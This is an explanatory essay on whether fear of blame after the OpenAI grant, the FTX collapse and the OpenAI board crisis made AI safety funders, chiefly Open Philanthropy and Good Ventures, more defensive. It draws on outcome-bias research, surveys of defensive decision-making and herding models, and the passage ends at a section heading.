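# Fear of blame and its effect on AI safety funding and strategy after OpenAI, FTX and the board crisis

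## The three episodes and the claim made about them

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, policy specialists, charities and donors who try to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. It grew up alongside effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many people who work on AI safety have never called themselves effective altruists, and many effective altruists work on other causes, such as malaria or farm animal welfare. But the two groups have shared staff, friendships and donors, and outsiders often treat them as one.

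Much of the shared money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a couple who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, the organization that decides where most of that money goes, began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), the couple has given over $4 billion across all causes with the organization's help, and its work on AI safety began in 2015. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists AI safety and the effective altruism community among the things the money has supported. No other philanthropic funder has given as much to AI safety, so a few people's decisions about what to fund can change what a large part of the field is able to do.

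### The episodes

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a small non-profit research organization. According to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from a partnership rather than the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, said he had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but acknowledged that it is hard to show what any one director changed. OpenAI has since become one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models, and critics say the grant gave money and credibility to a company that sped up AI development.

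FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist. In February 2022 its charitable foundation opened the Future Fund, which by that summer had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including some $20 million for work on AI. Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, ran the fund, and William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, advised it. Fortune (2022) reported that $15 million went to Longview, an organization that both men also advised. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the fund's leaders resigned together, saying they believed it could not honour many of its grants. Bankman-Fried had stolen over $8 billion from customers, according to *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). An appeals court upheld his conviction on 12 June 2026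 (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026).

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) said the reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors behind the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, and both she and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, so many people believed the safety community was responsible for the removal. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. By late on 21 November the company had agreed in principle to take Altman back, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023). His return became official on 29 November, as Metz reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*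 (2023). Of the four directors, only D'Angelo stayed on the new board, which Altman and Taylor announced in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*.

### Judging a decision by its result

It is hard to consider any of these decisions now without thinking about how it turned out. Psychologists distinguish two mistakes that people make when they know the outcome of a decision.

Outcome bias means rating a decision as worse because it turned out badly, when the result adds no information about how good the decision was at the time. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short accounts of medical decisions that stated the odds. In one, a physician performs a heart bypass on a man of 55. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of the people who have it. The students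 rated the physician's decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician had known the same things in both cases. Across all matched pairs of cases, the gap was 0.70 points. In 46% of the pairs, though, the students gave both versions the same rating, often because they remembered their earlier answer. A replication with 692 participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), also found the effect.

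Hindsight bias is the belief, after an event, that the result was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes it as the feeling that one "knew it all along". Someone who gave FTX no thought in the spring of 2022 but by December remembered always having found it suspicious was probably showing this bias.

*Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) distinguishes hindsight bias from outcome bias with the example of a risky operation that kills the patient. Observers show hindsight bias if they exaggerate how foreseeable the death was, and outcome bias if they think less of the surgeon because the patient died. They can show outcome bias even if they agree that the death was unlikely.

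Baron and Hershey thought hindsight could lead people to judge a decision by its result, because people who come to see a bad result as probable will think worse of whoever risked it. Blank and colleagues tested this soon after the 2012 Olympics by surveying 282 people in Britain and Germany about the decision to give London the Games. Respondents thought better of the decision if they thought the Games had gone well, and also if they saw a good result as foreseeable. But these were separate effects, and the researchers found no sign that success improved opinions of the decision by making the result seem foreseeable. This is one correlational study of an event that most respondents considered a success, so it should not carry much weight in a case of fraud. If the pattern holds more widely, though, proving that nobody could have foreseen the collapse of FTX would not stop people from thinking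 worse of those who took its money.

Baron and Hershey acknowledge that results are sometimes good evidence about decisions. An outsider who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a disaster as evidence of carelessness, which is why governments hold inquiries into accidents and seldom into successes. People can also learn from a result about the odds in similar cases, just as they can learn what is in an unfamiliar deck by drawing cards from it. But the students in the experiment had every relevant fact, so the result should not have affected their judgments.

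The board's announcement in November 2023 gave no example of the lack of candour it alleged. Former board members gave much fuller reasons under oath in 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Toner described "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and said he later backed Altman's return to try to save the company from destruction. Altman told the court that he was honest. Someone in 2023 might have concluded from the board's quick defeat that it had acted rashly. That conclusion may have been wrong, but it would not be outcome bias in the strict sense, because it was based on the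 little evidence available at the time.

### Defensive, legible and low-variance choices

So far this concerns people who judge decisions. The complaint about AI safety funding concerns what the people under judgement do next.

A defensive choice is one that someone makes to avoid blame, despite believing that another option would be better for the goal. For example, a doctor might order a scan that she thinks is pointless, in case the patient later sues. Such choices seem to be common. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a public administration and found that, on average, 2.5 of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year were defensive.

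Whether a choice is defensive depends on what the chooser believes. A grantmaker who turns down a campaign to slow AI development because she expects it to provoke a backlash and set back better efforts is being cautious, which may be good judgement. Her choice is defensive if she thinks the campaign is the best proposal she has received but turns it down because she does not want to answer for it if it fails. The applicant can't tell which reason applied, because the rejection letter is the same in both cases.

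People who want protection from blame are likely to choose options that are legible or low-variance. A legible option is easy for an outsider to check and justify, for example through credentials, metrics or a familiar form. A grant to a university institute with many publications is legible, but a year's salary for an unknown 22-year-old with an odd idea usually isn't. A low-variance option, such as funding an established training course for another year, has little chance of great success or great failure. Trying to steer a company from inside its boardroom has a wider range of possible results.

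Many safe-looking grants are both legible, meaning easy to justify on paper, and low-variance, but a grant can have one property without the other. The OpenAI grant took a familiar form, general support for a non-profit with a published rationale, yet its possible results ranged from real influence over a leading AI developer to having helped speed up a dangerous technology. A small stipend for an unknown student is hard to justify on paper but unlikely to do much harm. A funder who retreats to legible grants will therefore drop different projects from one who retreats to low-variance ones.

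### The claim

Some people in and around the AI safety community say that the three episodes left funders and organizations afraid. On their account, decision-makers now pick what is easy to defend over what would do the most good, because they expect others to judge them by results that they cannot control. Stated loosely, this is almost impossible to argue with, since anyone can read fear into a rejected application. It becomes testable as a chain of four links:

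1. The episodes caused blame. People criticized the funders and organizations involved, and some of the criticism landed on people who had made none of the decisions, which is known as reputational spillover. Public criticism, lost donors and lost access to officials would all be evidence.
2. The blame followed results more than the quality of the decisions. The way to check is to ask what a careful person could have known at the time, and whether the critics objected before the result was in. Some did: the OpenAI grant drew objections in 2017, when nobody knew how it would turn out, and outcome bias cannot explain those.
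3. Decision-makers came to expect such blame. Their own statements are the best evidence here, along with new procedures, such as reviews of how a grant would look in the press.
4. They then chose options they thought worse. To show this, one needs to know how a decision-maker ranked the options in private and then see a lower-ranked one win.

The last link is the hardest to establish and matters most. If it doesn't hold, people may have been quite anxious without making defensive choices.

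A change in a funder's behaviour does not by itself prove that fear of blame caused it. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy announced that it would raise its bar for grants aimed at the long-term future, including those on AI. Fear could explain that, but so could having less money and more applicants. Open Philanthropy's available capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, and many projects that had relied on FTX now needed other funding. The board crisis raises a similar problem. A funder that watched OpenAI's staff undo the board's decision within days might reasonably take it as evidence that a board seat brings less influence than it once seemed to, and stop paying for board seats for that reason rather than out of fear.

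The motive can also be mixed. A funder who avoids a controversial project because a scandal would damage the cause as well as the funder is still pursuing the goal. The claim could also be true without any visible change, since total spending on AI safety could double while the strangest and most ambitious proposals stopped getting funded.

People who have followed these events disagree about which links in the chain hold. Some accept the whole chain: fear of blame narrowed what funders would support and which risks organizations would take, and this harmed safety. Others agree that funders dropped some kinds of work but deny that the funders thought they were choosing worse options, because they felt responsible for whatever carried their name and had limited attention. A third group sees no lasting retreat and points to the money and people that have gone into AI safety since 2023. A fourth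 disputes the second link, arguing that the community earned the blame and has learned too little from it.

Some evidence from before the collapse supports that last view. *How could we have avoided this*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written after FTX fell, lists what people in the movement already knew or could have known. About half the staff of Alameda, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, had left at one time, and some effective altruists probably knew the people who left. Bankman-Fried's fortune made up a very large share of the movement's wealth, so anything that ruined him would hurt everyone who relied on it. About six months before the collapse, Peter Wildeford, a researcher in the movement, had pointed out the possible risk to the movement's reputation.

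## How the expectation of blame changes a decision

The Forum post on FTX lists warning signs people could have noticed before the collapse. Decision-makers who expect critics to ask what they knew at the time have a reason to look harder for such signs. If they expect critics to look only at the result, they have a reason to avoid anything that might end badly, however good the odds. Experiments on outcome bias suggest that decision-makers should expect plenty of criticism based on results, even from people who disapprove of judging decisions that way.

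### How results sway the people who judge

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether a decision's outcome should affect its rating. Seven said it should not and one was unsure, yet those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successes higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points on a scale from −3 to 3.

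The students read both versions of each story, but in the replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, each participant read only one version of the bypass story. They rated the decision 1.78 on average if the patient lived and 0.68 if he died. That gap is wider than the one in 1988, but the comparison is rough because the replication used one story and the original used fifteen. Unlike the students, most of these participants thought the outcome ought to count. Among the 44 who thought it should not, the averages still differed, at 1.71 and 0.96.

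The gap also depended on who made the decision. It was 0.86 points when the patient chose the operation for himself and 1.36 when his physician chose it for him. Participants rated patient and physician about equally after a success but judged the physician more harshly after a death. A grantmaker who spends a donor's money is closer to the physician's position than to the patient's.

Even after a death, however, the physician's average rating was 0.45, which is still on the side of the scale for correct decisions. Losing some approval is a milder penalty than the public criticism that followed FTX. The replication also had no group that read the story without an ending, so it cannot show whether the death lowered ratings or the recovery raised them.

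Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments comes closer to a funder's choice between a risky option and a safe one. Forty people rated choices between sums of money, this time on a scale from −30 to 30. In one story, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. If he gambled and won, the average rating was 7.5, and if he lost, it was −6.5. If he took the $200, the rating was 15.1 when he learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when he learned that it would have won. So a man who cared only about his rating should have taken the $200, whether or not the gamble would have won.

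Some raters may have preferred certainty, which is reasonable when a person can choose only once. The pattern also depended on one option being certain. When the options were a 25% chance of $200 and a 20% chance of $300, raters gave the riskier choice 5.2 after it lost, about the same as the other choice after it won. This suggests that a funder's failed gamble would draw the most disapproval when there was an obviously dependable alternative.

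People can also lose the freedom to make the next decision after a poor result. In the last of the 1988 experiments, 111 members of a university class imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with $20 at stake for each of them on every draw. They said how willing they would be to let the classmate go on choosing, both before and after learning the results of two draws. After two wins, 18 of 56 became more willing and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 5 of 55 became more willing and 20 became less willing. The pattern held even in a version where the losing classmate had reasoned better than the winning one, by abandoning an unfamiliar deck after it produced a bad card. More than half the class did not change their minds, so a decision-maker might worry about losing this freedom after a poor result, but the loss is far from certain.

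### What people report doing about it

None of this shows that decision-makers change what they choose. The main evidence that they do is a survey by Artinger and colleagues of managers in a large German public administration. The managers reported an average of 2.5 defensive decisions in ten, with 80% reporting at least one and 17% reporting five or more. Defensive decisions were common at every level of the hierarchy.

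The figure of 2.5 relies on managers' accounts of their own motives, so it could be too low or too high. The researchers think it is too low, because managers would rather not admit to such choices even anonymously. Bosses also had to pass the survey invitation down to their subordinates, and a boss who feared embarrassing answers could have failed to do so. Managers who had convinced themselves that the safe option was best wouldn't have reported it either. But the researchers opened the survey question by telling managers that such decisions are frequent, which makes them easier to admit to and hints at the expected answer. They also asked about decisions that "had a defensive component", which could include ones the manager would have made anyway.

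The managers' examples are more informative than the average, and they make the survey less directly relevant to funders. Of 298 usable examples, 35% were about avoiding conflict, usually with colleagues or subordinates, and 19% were about giving in to pressure from above. One manager avoided a confrontation by keeping a senior colleague on the team, despite being fairly confident that this would harm it. Another hired an internal candidate over a better one from outside because superiors wanted it. A third stayed with a bad IT supplier because nobody made the effort to find another, which looks more like inertia than fear. All of these count as defensive in the survey, but few resemble a grantmaker's decision to turn down a promising but risky project because it might fail in public. The share of decisions that fit that description must be well below a quarter.

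Artinger and colleagues name a team's approach to failure as a major cause of defensive decisions. They asked managers, for example, whether their team's first response to an error was to look for the person responsible. Managers whose teams handled failure more constructively reported fewer defensive decisions, a moderate correlation of −0.31. The link may not be causal. Each manager described both the team and their own decisions in the same questionnaire, so a disgruntled manager could have described both too negatively. The researchers' fullest statistical model, which included job satisfaction, age and several other factors, explained about 13% of the variation between managers. They acknowledge that establishing causation would take an experiment.

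*Defensive decision making* (Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues, 2021) surveyed British workers about their workplaces and, six weeks later, about how they made decisions. Of the 225 people who answered the first survey, 187 answered the second. Those who felt their team was a safe place to take personal risks were less defensive in their decisions, and those who feared for their jobs were more defensive. The delay makes it less likely that a passing bad mood explains these results. But the second survey measured defensiveness by whether people agreed with statements such as "I like to leave risky decisions to others". Someone could agree with that without ever having chosen an option they believed was worse, so the study measured something closer to a dislike of risky decisions.

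### Defensive medicine

Doctors have a stronger reason than most managers to protect themselves, because a patient can sue. Marx-Fleck and colleagues cite a 2005 survey in which 93% of 824 American physicians said they practised defensive medicine, for instance by ordering unnecessary tests, biopsies or surgery. The figure doesn't measure how often they did so.

Estimates of how much fear of lawsuits adds to American health spending vary widely. Marx-Fleck and colleagues cite research from 2010 that put it at 2–3% of spending, or about $46 billion a year. Artinger and colleagues cite a figure of 30%, which on the same base would be at least $460 billion. The cost is hard to measure partly because a doctor may order a scan to reassure the patient, to check for a problem and for legal cover all at once, and it isn't clear how much of the bill to attribute to legal cover. The lower figure seems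 safer to rely on because it comes from an attempt to estimate this cost, while the higher one comes from a 2009 working paper on physicians' opinions by a company called Jackson Healthcare.

If the lower figure is about right, nearly every doctor makes some defensive choices, but those choices account for only a small part of what doctors spend. The same could be true of grantmakers. Even if most of them have at some time turned down a good proposal out of fear, fear may not have changed where much of the money went.

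### Being wrong in company

A defensive choice can be risky. According to Marx-Fleck and colleagues, quite a few analysts before the 2008 financial crisis understood that they were holding bad assets but went along with everyone else. Selling would have been better for their employers, but the analysts would have looked foolish if the boom had continued.

The economists Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, built a model of this behaviour. They argue that managers may copy one another and ignore what they privately know. This is wasteful for society but can be rational for a manager who is worried about reputation. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sets the model out in steps:

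1. Two managers, A and B, each consider the same kind of investment. Each of them is either "smart" or "dumb", and nobody knows which, including the managers themselves.
2. Each gets a private hint that the investment is good or bad. A smart manager's hint is usually right, while a dumb manager's is noise. If both are smart, they get the same hint.
3. A decides first, and B sees the decision before making one.
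4. Everyone learns whether the investment was good, and then revises their opinion of each manager. The managers care about nothing except that opinion.

Suppose that half of all managers are smart, that a smart manager's hint is right 80% of the time, and that the investment starts out with even odds. A's hint is bad, so A declines to invest. B's hint is good. The two hints cancel out, which leaves B thinking that the odds are still even. If onlookers assume that B acts on the private hint, this is how likely they will think it that B is smart:

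| B's decision | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invests, against A's example | 53% | 13% |
| Declines, like A | 65% | 46% |

B can expect an average of 33% from investing and 56% from copying A, mainly because two smart managers never disagree in this model. If they disagree, at least one of them must be dumb. Being wrong alone is very damaging, but being wrong with A does little harm, because two smart managers might have received the same misleading hint. B therefore copies A, whatever B's private hint was. Once onlookers realise this, they can learn nothing about B's ability from the decision, and B's knowledge about the investment goes unused.

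This result usually doesn't depend on smart managers sharing information, although Scharfstein and Stein thought it did. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed this in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper. Scharfstein and Stein had assumed that a manager's hint reveals nothing about the manager's own ability. In a symmetrical case like the one above, that is true only if the investment starts with exactly even odds. With other odds, B may copy A even if smart managers get their information independently. So funders with quite different sources could still copy one another.

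Yan (2025), in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, developed another version of the herding model. It predicts that people with a high reputation will copy others less, because they trust their own information more and can survive a mistake, and that experts with similar information will copy each other more. Yan tested the model on stock analysts by comparing award winners with runners-up of similar ability, and the results were broadly consistent with it. If the results carry over to philanthropy, a scandal that damages a funder's reputation would make that funder more likely to follow others.

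### A bold grant and a safe one

Blame can reverse a choice even when the person choosing cares a great deal about doing good. Suppose a grantmaker can afford only one of two grants. The bold one has a 20% chance of producing 100 units of good and otherwise produces nothing. The safe one has a 90% chance of producing 10 units. If the grant fails, she will be blamed, which she dislikes as much as losing 15 units of good for the bold grant or 5 for the safe one. The blame affects only her and doesn't reflect harm to anyone else.

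| | Bold grant | Safe grant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected good | 20% × 100 = 20 | 90% × 10 = 9 |
| Expected blame | 80% × 15 = 12 | 10% × 5 = 0.5 |
| Net value to the grantmaker | 8 | 8.5 |

She picks the safe grant, although she knows it is worth 11 units less to the world. The bold grant fails more often, and she loses more when it does. Both differences are needed to make her choose the safe grant. If she lost 15 units from a failure of either grant, the bold grant would score 8 and the safe one 7.5, so she would pick the bold one.

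Suppose instead that critics blame only careless failures, and that she has researched both proposals carefully. She expects no blame from either, so she compares 20 with 9 and picks the bold grant. Neither the odds nor her courage has changed. But critics must be able to tell a careless failure from an unlucky one, which is hard if they do not know what information she had.

In this example, critics would have to excuse only a few of her failures for her to choose the bold grant. If they blamed her for 90% of them, the bold grant would still be worth more to her, at 9.2 units against 8.55. She would choose the safe grant only if they blamed her for more than about 96%. Much less blame would change her choice if the grants were closer in value. If the bold grant had a 12% chance of success, it would be worth 12 units before counting blame, against the safe grant's 9, and she would switch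 to the safe grant if critics blamed her for about a quarter of her failures. The world would lose only 3 units from that switch. Fear of blame should therefore decide close calls much more often than lopsided ones, and most of the damage would come from many small losses, unless the blame is both heavy and almost certain.

The example leaves out praise. A grantmaker who expected great credit for a bold success might pick the bold grant for selfish reasons, even when it was the worse of the two. The example also assumes that nobody blames the grantmaker for the 11 units she gave up. This is realistic for most grants, because outsiders seldom find out what a rejected project would have achieved. The people who rated gambles in 1988 did rate a man lower for missing a win, but only because the researchers told them what he had missed.

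A grantmaker might lean towards safe projects even without critics. *Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2020) reports that people were keener to improve their chances of success when those chances were already high, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Lewis and Simmons attribute this to a form of outcome bias that operates before the result is known. A grantmaker with the same habit would rather raise the safe grant's chances from 80% to 90%, which adds 1 unit of expected good, than raise the bold grant's from 10% to 20%, which adds 10.

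### A field with few funders

If most investors turn down a promising but odd company, another investor can still back it and make a fortune. Suppose that each of ten investors has a 70% chance of rejecting the company out of fear, and that they decide independently. The chance that all ten reject it is about 3%. A charity that can realistically apply to only one large funder, with the same fear, has a 70% chance of rejection. Adding a few smaller funders helps less than it seems to if they copy the large one, as B copies A. Under Yan's model, we would expect quite a lot of copying in AI safety, where funders tend to read the same research and know many of the same people.

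Philanthropists also have no profit figure they can use to defend the risks they take. A venture capitalist can lose everything on most companies and still show investors a good return on the whole fund. When critics pick out a foundation's one bad grant, the foundation has no comparable total to cite in response. The problem is worse in AI safety, where the greatest success would be a catastrophe that never happens. Nobody can be sure which grant, if any, prevented a disaster, even though a failed grant may be easy to identify.

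There are also good reasons to expect concentrated funding to make a field bolder. A foundation has no voters to remove it and no shareholders to sell their stake. Its donors can lose friends and standing, but critics can't take away their money. A couple who supply most of a funder's budget can also tell its staff that they expect many grants to fail, and the staff then have only that couple to satisfy, rather than a large and impatient public. In the two-grant example, that could reduce the penalty for a bold failure from 15 to almost nothing. Concentration can therefore make a field bolder or more timid, depending on how the few people in charge respond to criticism, whereas any one funder's temperament matters less when there are many funders.

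The German survey suggests that having no voters may protect foundations from defensive decisions less than it seems to. About a third of the managers said that elected local politicians directly influenced their work, yet Artinger and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of defensive decisions between these managers and the rest. Managers did mention politics to explain such decisions, but the researchers suspect that some were using politicians as a scapegoat. Few managers mentioned legal consequences. Most of the pressure they described came from colleagues, subordinates and superiors, all of whom are also present in a foundation. A junior grantmaker who hopes for promotion or another job in the same small field cannot shrug off bad publicity as a donor may be able to.

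Private companies have no voters either, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Play it safe!* (2019) reported preliminary findings which suggested that defensive decisions were even more common there than in public administration. The institute gave no figures, and two of the survey's three authors had co-founded a spin-off company, Simply Rational, so the finding is weak evidence until someone publishes the data.

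None of these researchers studied people who give away money, whose work differs in ways that could matter. A physician considering a bypass operation knows the odds reasonably well because surgeons have done it thousands of times, but a grantmaker considering a new approach to AI safety has to guess. Critics can then more easily call the guess foolish afterwards, and the grantmaker can more easily lower it a little until the safe option looks best. A grantmaker who does this is avoiding blame without knowing it, and would sincerely say in a survey that the decision was not defensive.

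Blame for a grant can also come much later than blame for a medical decision. A patient who dies in surgery dies within hours, and the family knows which doctor recommended the operation. The results of a grant to an AI company may take a decade to become clear, by which time the person who approved it may have left. A grantmaker who thought only about her own career might worry less about such a grant than about a smaller one that could embarrass her next month.

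## The case that fear of blame narrowed what funders support

Critics of the largest AI safety funder say that it began avoiding that kind of embarrassment in 2023 or 2024, and that good projects lost funding as a result. Much of their evidence mixes two worries. A grantmaker who fears blame worries that a project may fail or do harm and that people will hold her responsible. A grantmaker who dislikes controversy expects people to object to the project however well it goes. Imagining that the grant succeeds helps to tell these worries apart. If OpenAI had become a model of caution, few people would now criticize Open Philanthropy for funding it. But a newspaper columnist can mock a grant for research on insect suffering even if the research is excellent.

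Funders can make defensive choices because they fear being judged by results or because they fear looking silly. The claim about OpenAI, FTX and the board crisis is that funders came to fear being judged by results, so a funder who avoids insect welfare because it sounds silly is not evidence for that claim.

### The June 2024 exits

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also planned, by default, not to expand into new causes in the near term. Oliver Habryka, the decision's most persistent critic, later estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, which would put the grants it was ending at less than $30 million a year. He gave the estimate in a debate under *lukeprog's quick takes*, posts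 by Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy grants at Open Philanthropy.

Good Ventures said that working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin" and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt more committed to. It apologized to the grantees and wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It acknowledged that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good, and that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

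Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said in *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures* (2024) that staff would therefore apply a higher bar to any grant that could draw on "limited Good Ventures bandwidth", meaning the time and energy of its leaders. Staff could now turn down even a small grant if it was awkward to explain.

The admission about lost opportunities is useful evidence for the view that fear of blame narrowed funding, because funders seldom admit this. But any funder with limited money or time gives up good opportunities, and Good Ventures said its constraint was time. Also, the people who ranked the proposals didn't make the decision. If Moskovitz and Tuna sincerely thought insect welfare mattered less than chicken welfare, dropping it wasn't a defensive choice, even if all of Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed.

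### The areas that lost funding

Neither organization published a list of the sub-causes. Grantees and critics pieced one together, partly in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some of their reports are much better supported than others.

| Area | Who reported the loss or refusal | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
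| Digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally) | Berger | Yes, by Berger, as a new area that staff had wanted to explore |
| Wild animal welfare | Several grantees | Yes, by grantees and by Good Ventures |
| Farmed shrimp and insects | Rethink Priorities, the Shrimp Welfare Project and others | Yes, by grantees |
| Building the rationality community | Habryka | By Habryka as a grantee, who says that staff confirmed it to him privately |
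| Right-of-center AI policy work | Habryka | In part, by Muehlhauser |
| Community building among school pupils | Leaf, a grantee | By the grantee, as an Open Philanthropy policy |
| Human genetic engineering | Habryka and another commenter | No |

The best-documented losses were at animal charities. In *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)*, Good Ventures described a final $200,000 as an "exit grant". Wild Animal Initiative, which had relied on Open Philanthropy for about half its budget, planned to cut its own grantmaking from $2 million to $670,000, according to *Wild Animal Initiative 2024 review and 2025 plans*. The Shrimp Welfare Project had received 80–90% of its money from Open Philanthropy. The Navigation Fund agreed to fill both gaps through the end of 2026. At least one charity still reportedly thought that letting the foundation name it in connection with the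 rescue funding would be a PR risk, according to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*. This concern reflected a dislike of controversy, since nobody was worried that the rescue would go wrong.

None of this was AI safety work, so it is relevant mainly as a sign of how the same donors made decisions. The loss to work on digital minds is harder to measure. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, believed it had lost significant funding for work on digital sentience but called its estimate speculative. Good Ventures reopened the area to funding in October 2025.

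People disagreed most about right-of-center policy. Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund anyone even close to right of center, and the leader of another organization replied only, "This is false." Other commenters pointed to grants for a conservative Norwegian think tank, for the Niskanen Center's work on immigration, and for a criminal justice program at the American Conservative Union in 2021. Habryka answered that he had meant American politics, which excludes the Norwegian example, and the 2021 grant came well before the change he was describing.

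Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy", but said that the boundaries were fuzzy and far narrower than critics had claimed. His team recommended such work to other donors instead. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for it, but that there were too few good proposals. He did not explain Good Ventures' reluctance, which may have come from political disagreement rather than fear of blame or dislike of controversy.

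The rationality community is a network of people who try to improve their own reasoning, and many early ideas about AI risk developed within it. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong, the community's main online forum. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes a Lightcone appeal for donations, which says Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for projects involving "almost any amount" of rationality community building. The appeal attributes this to reputational costs for Moskovitz. A reader commenting on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* said instead that Moskovitz had moral objections to views on race that he saw in parts of the community, and that reputation was secondary, though the reader admitted to knowing little of the background. If the reader was right, Moskovitz was acting on his values,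 and this exit should not count as defensive.

Almost all of these areas would attract objections even if the projects went perfectly. People who think it absurd to worry about the feelings of software would still think so if the research succeeded. The rule about school pupils may be an exception, because a funder could well fear being held responsible for harm to a child. But Leaf gave no reason for the rule, and wanting to protect children would be reason enough.

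The exits also have little in common with the three episodes. A funder reacting to OpenAI, FTX and the board crisis would have most reason to avoid AI companies, volatile donors and boardroom influence, and hardly any reason to avoid shrimp welfare. One commenter on the June announcement noted that most of the bad press in the previous year had concerned areas Good Ventures was still funding, such as catastrophic risk from AI. The commenter named one possible exception, Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that effective altruists had bought as a conference venue with an Open Philanthropy grant.

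Critics of the exits can reply that a donor tired of criticism will cut whatever he least wants to defend, wherever the criticism came from. FTX would then have made the donor less willing to put up with trouble in general, and he would have cut the unusual projects because they were the easiest to let go. This is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because almost any cut could then count as a result of FTX.

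### Habryka's account

In a podcast that co-host Elizabeth Van Nostrand summarized in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Habryka said that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. By his account, a project now had to be good and also carry *obviously* low reputational risk. A project whose low risk took some explaining had trouble getting funded, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

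Habryka is not a neutral witness, because Lightcone lost its funding from Good Ventures and he has said he considers Open Philanthropy's work as a whole bad for the world. The podcast was also one-sided, which both hosts and Habryka regretted. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. But Habryka had spoken with Open Philanthropy's staff for years and had seen its attitude to Lightcone change firsthand.

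His dates fit FTX better than the board crisis. The board crisis began in November 2023, so it can't have caused a change in mid-2023, but either event could have contributed to one in early 2024. The summary ties the change to Moskovitz's concern for his reputation and not to any single event, so the link to the three episodes is inferred from the timing.

The work being cut made up less than 5% of the budget, but Habryka argued in the comments on the June announcement that strange ideas had brought the field much of its talent and money. He thought three wealthy donors, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, had come to support the field partly because of work on topics such as decision theory and the very long-term future. If he is right, cutting this work saves the funder some embarrassment now, but the field will lose supporters later. Another commenter made a similar point about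 animal welfare, arguing that some of the most cost-effective projects, such as stunning shrimp before slaughter, found funding only because effective altruists had once been willing to take odd questions seriously.

William MacAskill has compared topics that are neglected today, such as AI welfare and the concentration of power, to the risk of an AI takeover in about 2014, when very few people worked on it. A funder who had insisted on respectable subjects then would have missed AI safety, a field that funders now spend a great deal of money on. But people remember the strange ideas that worked out and forget the rest, so we can't infer from this example how many of today's odd proposals deserve support.

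### How a preference becomes a rule

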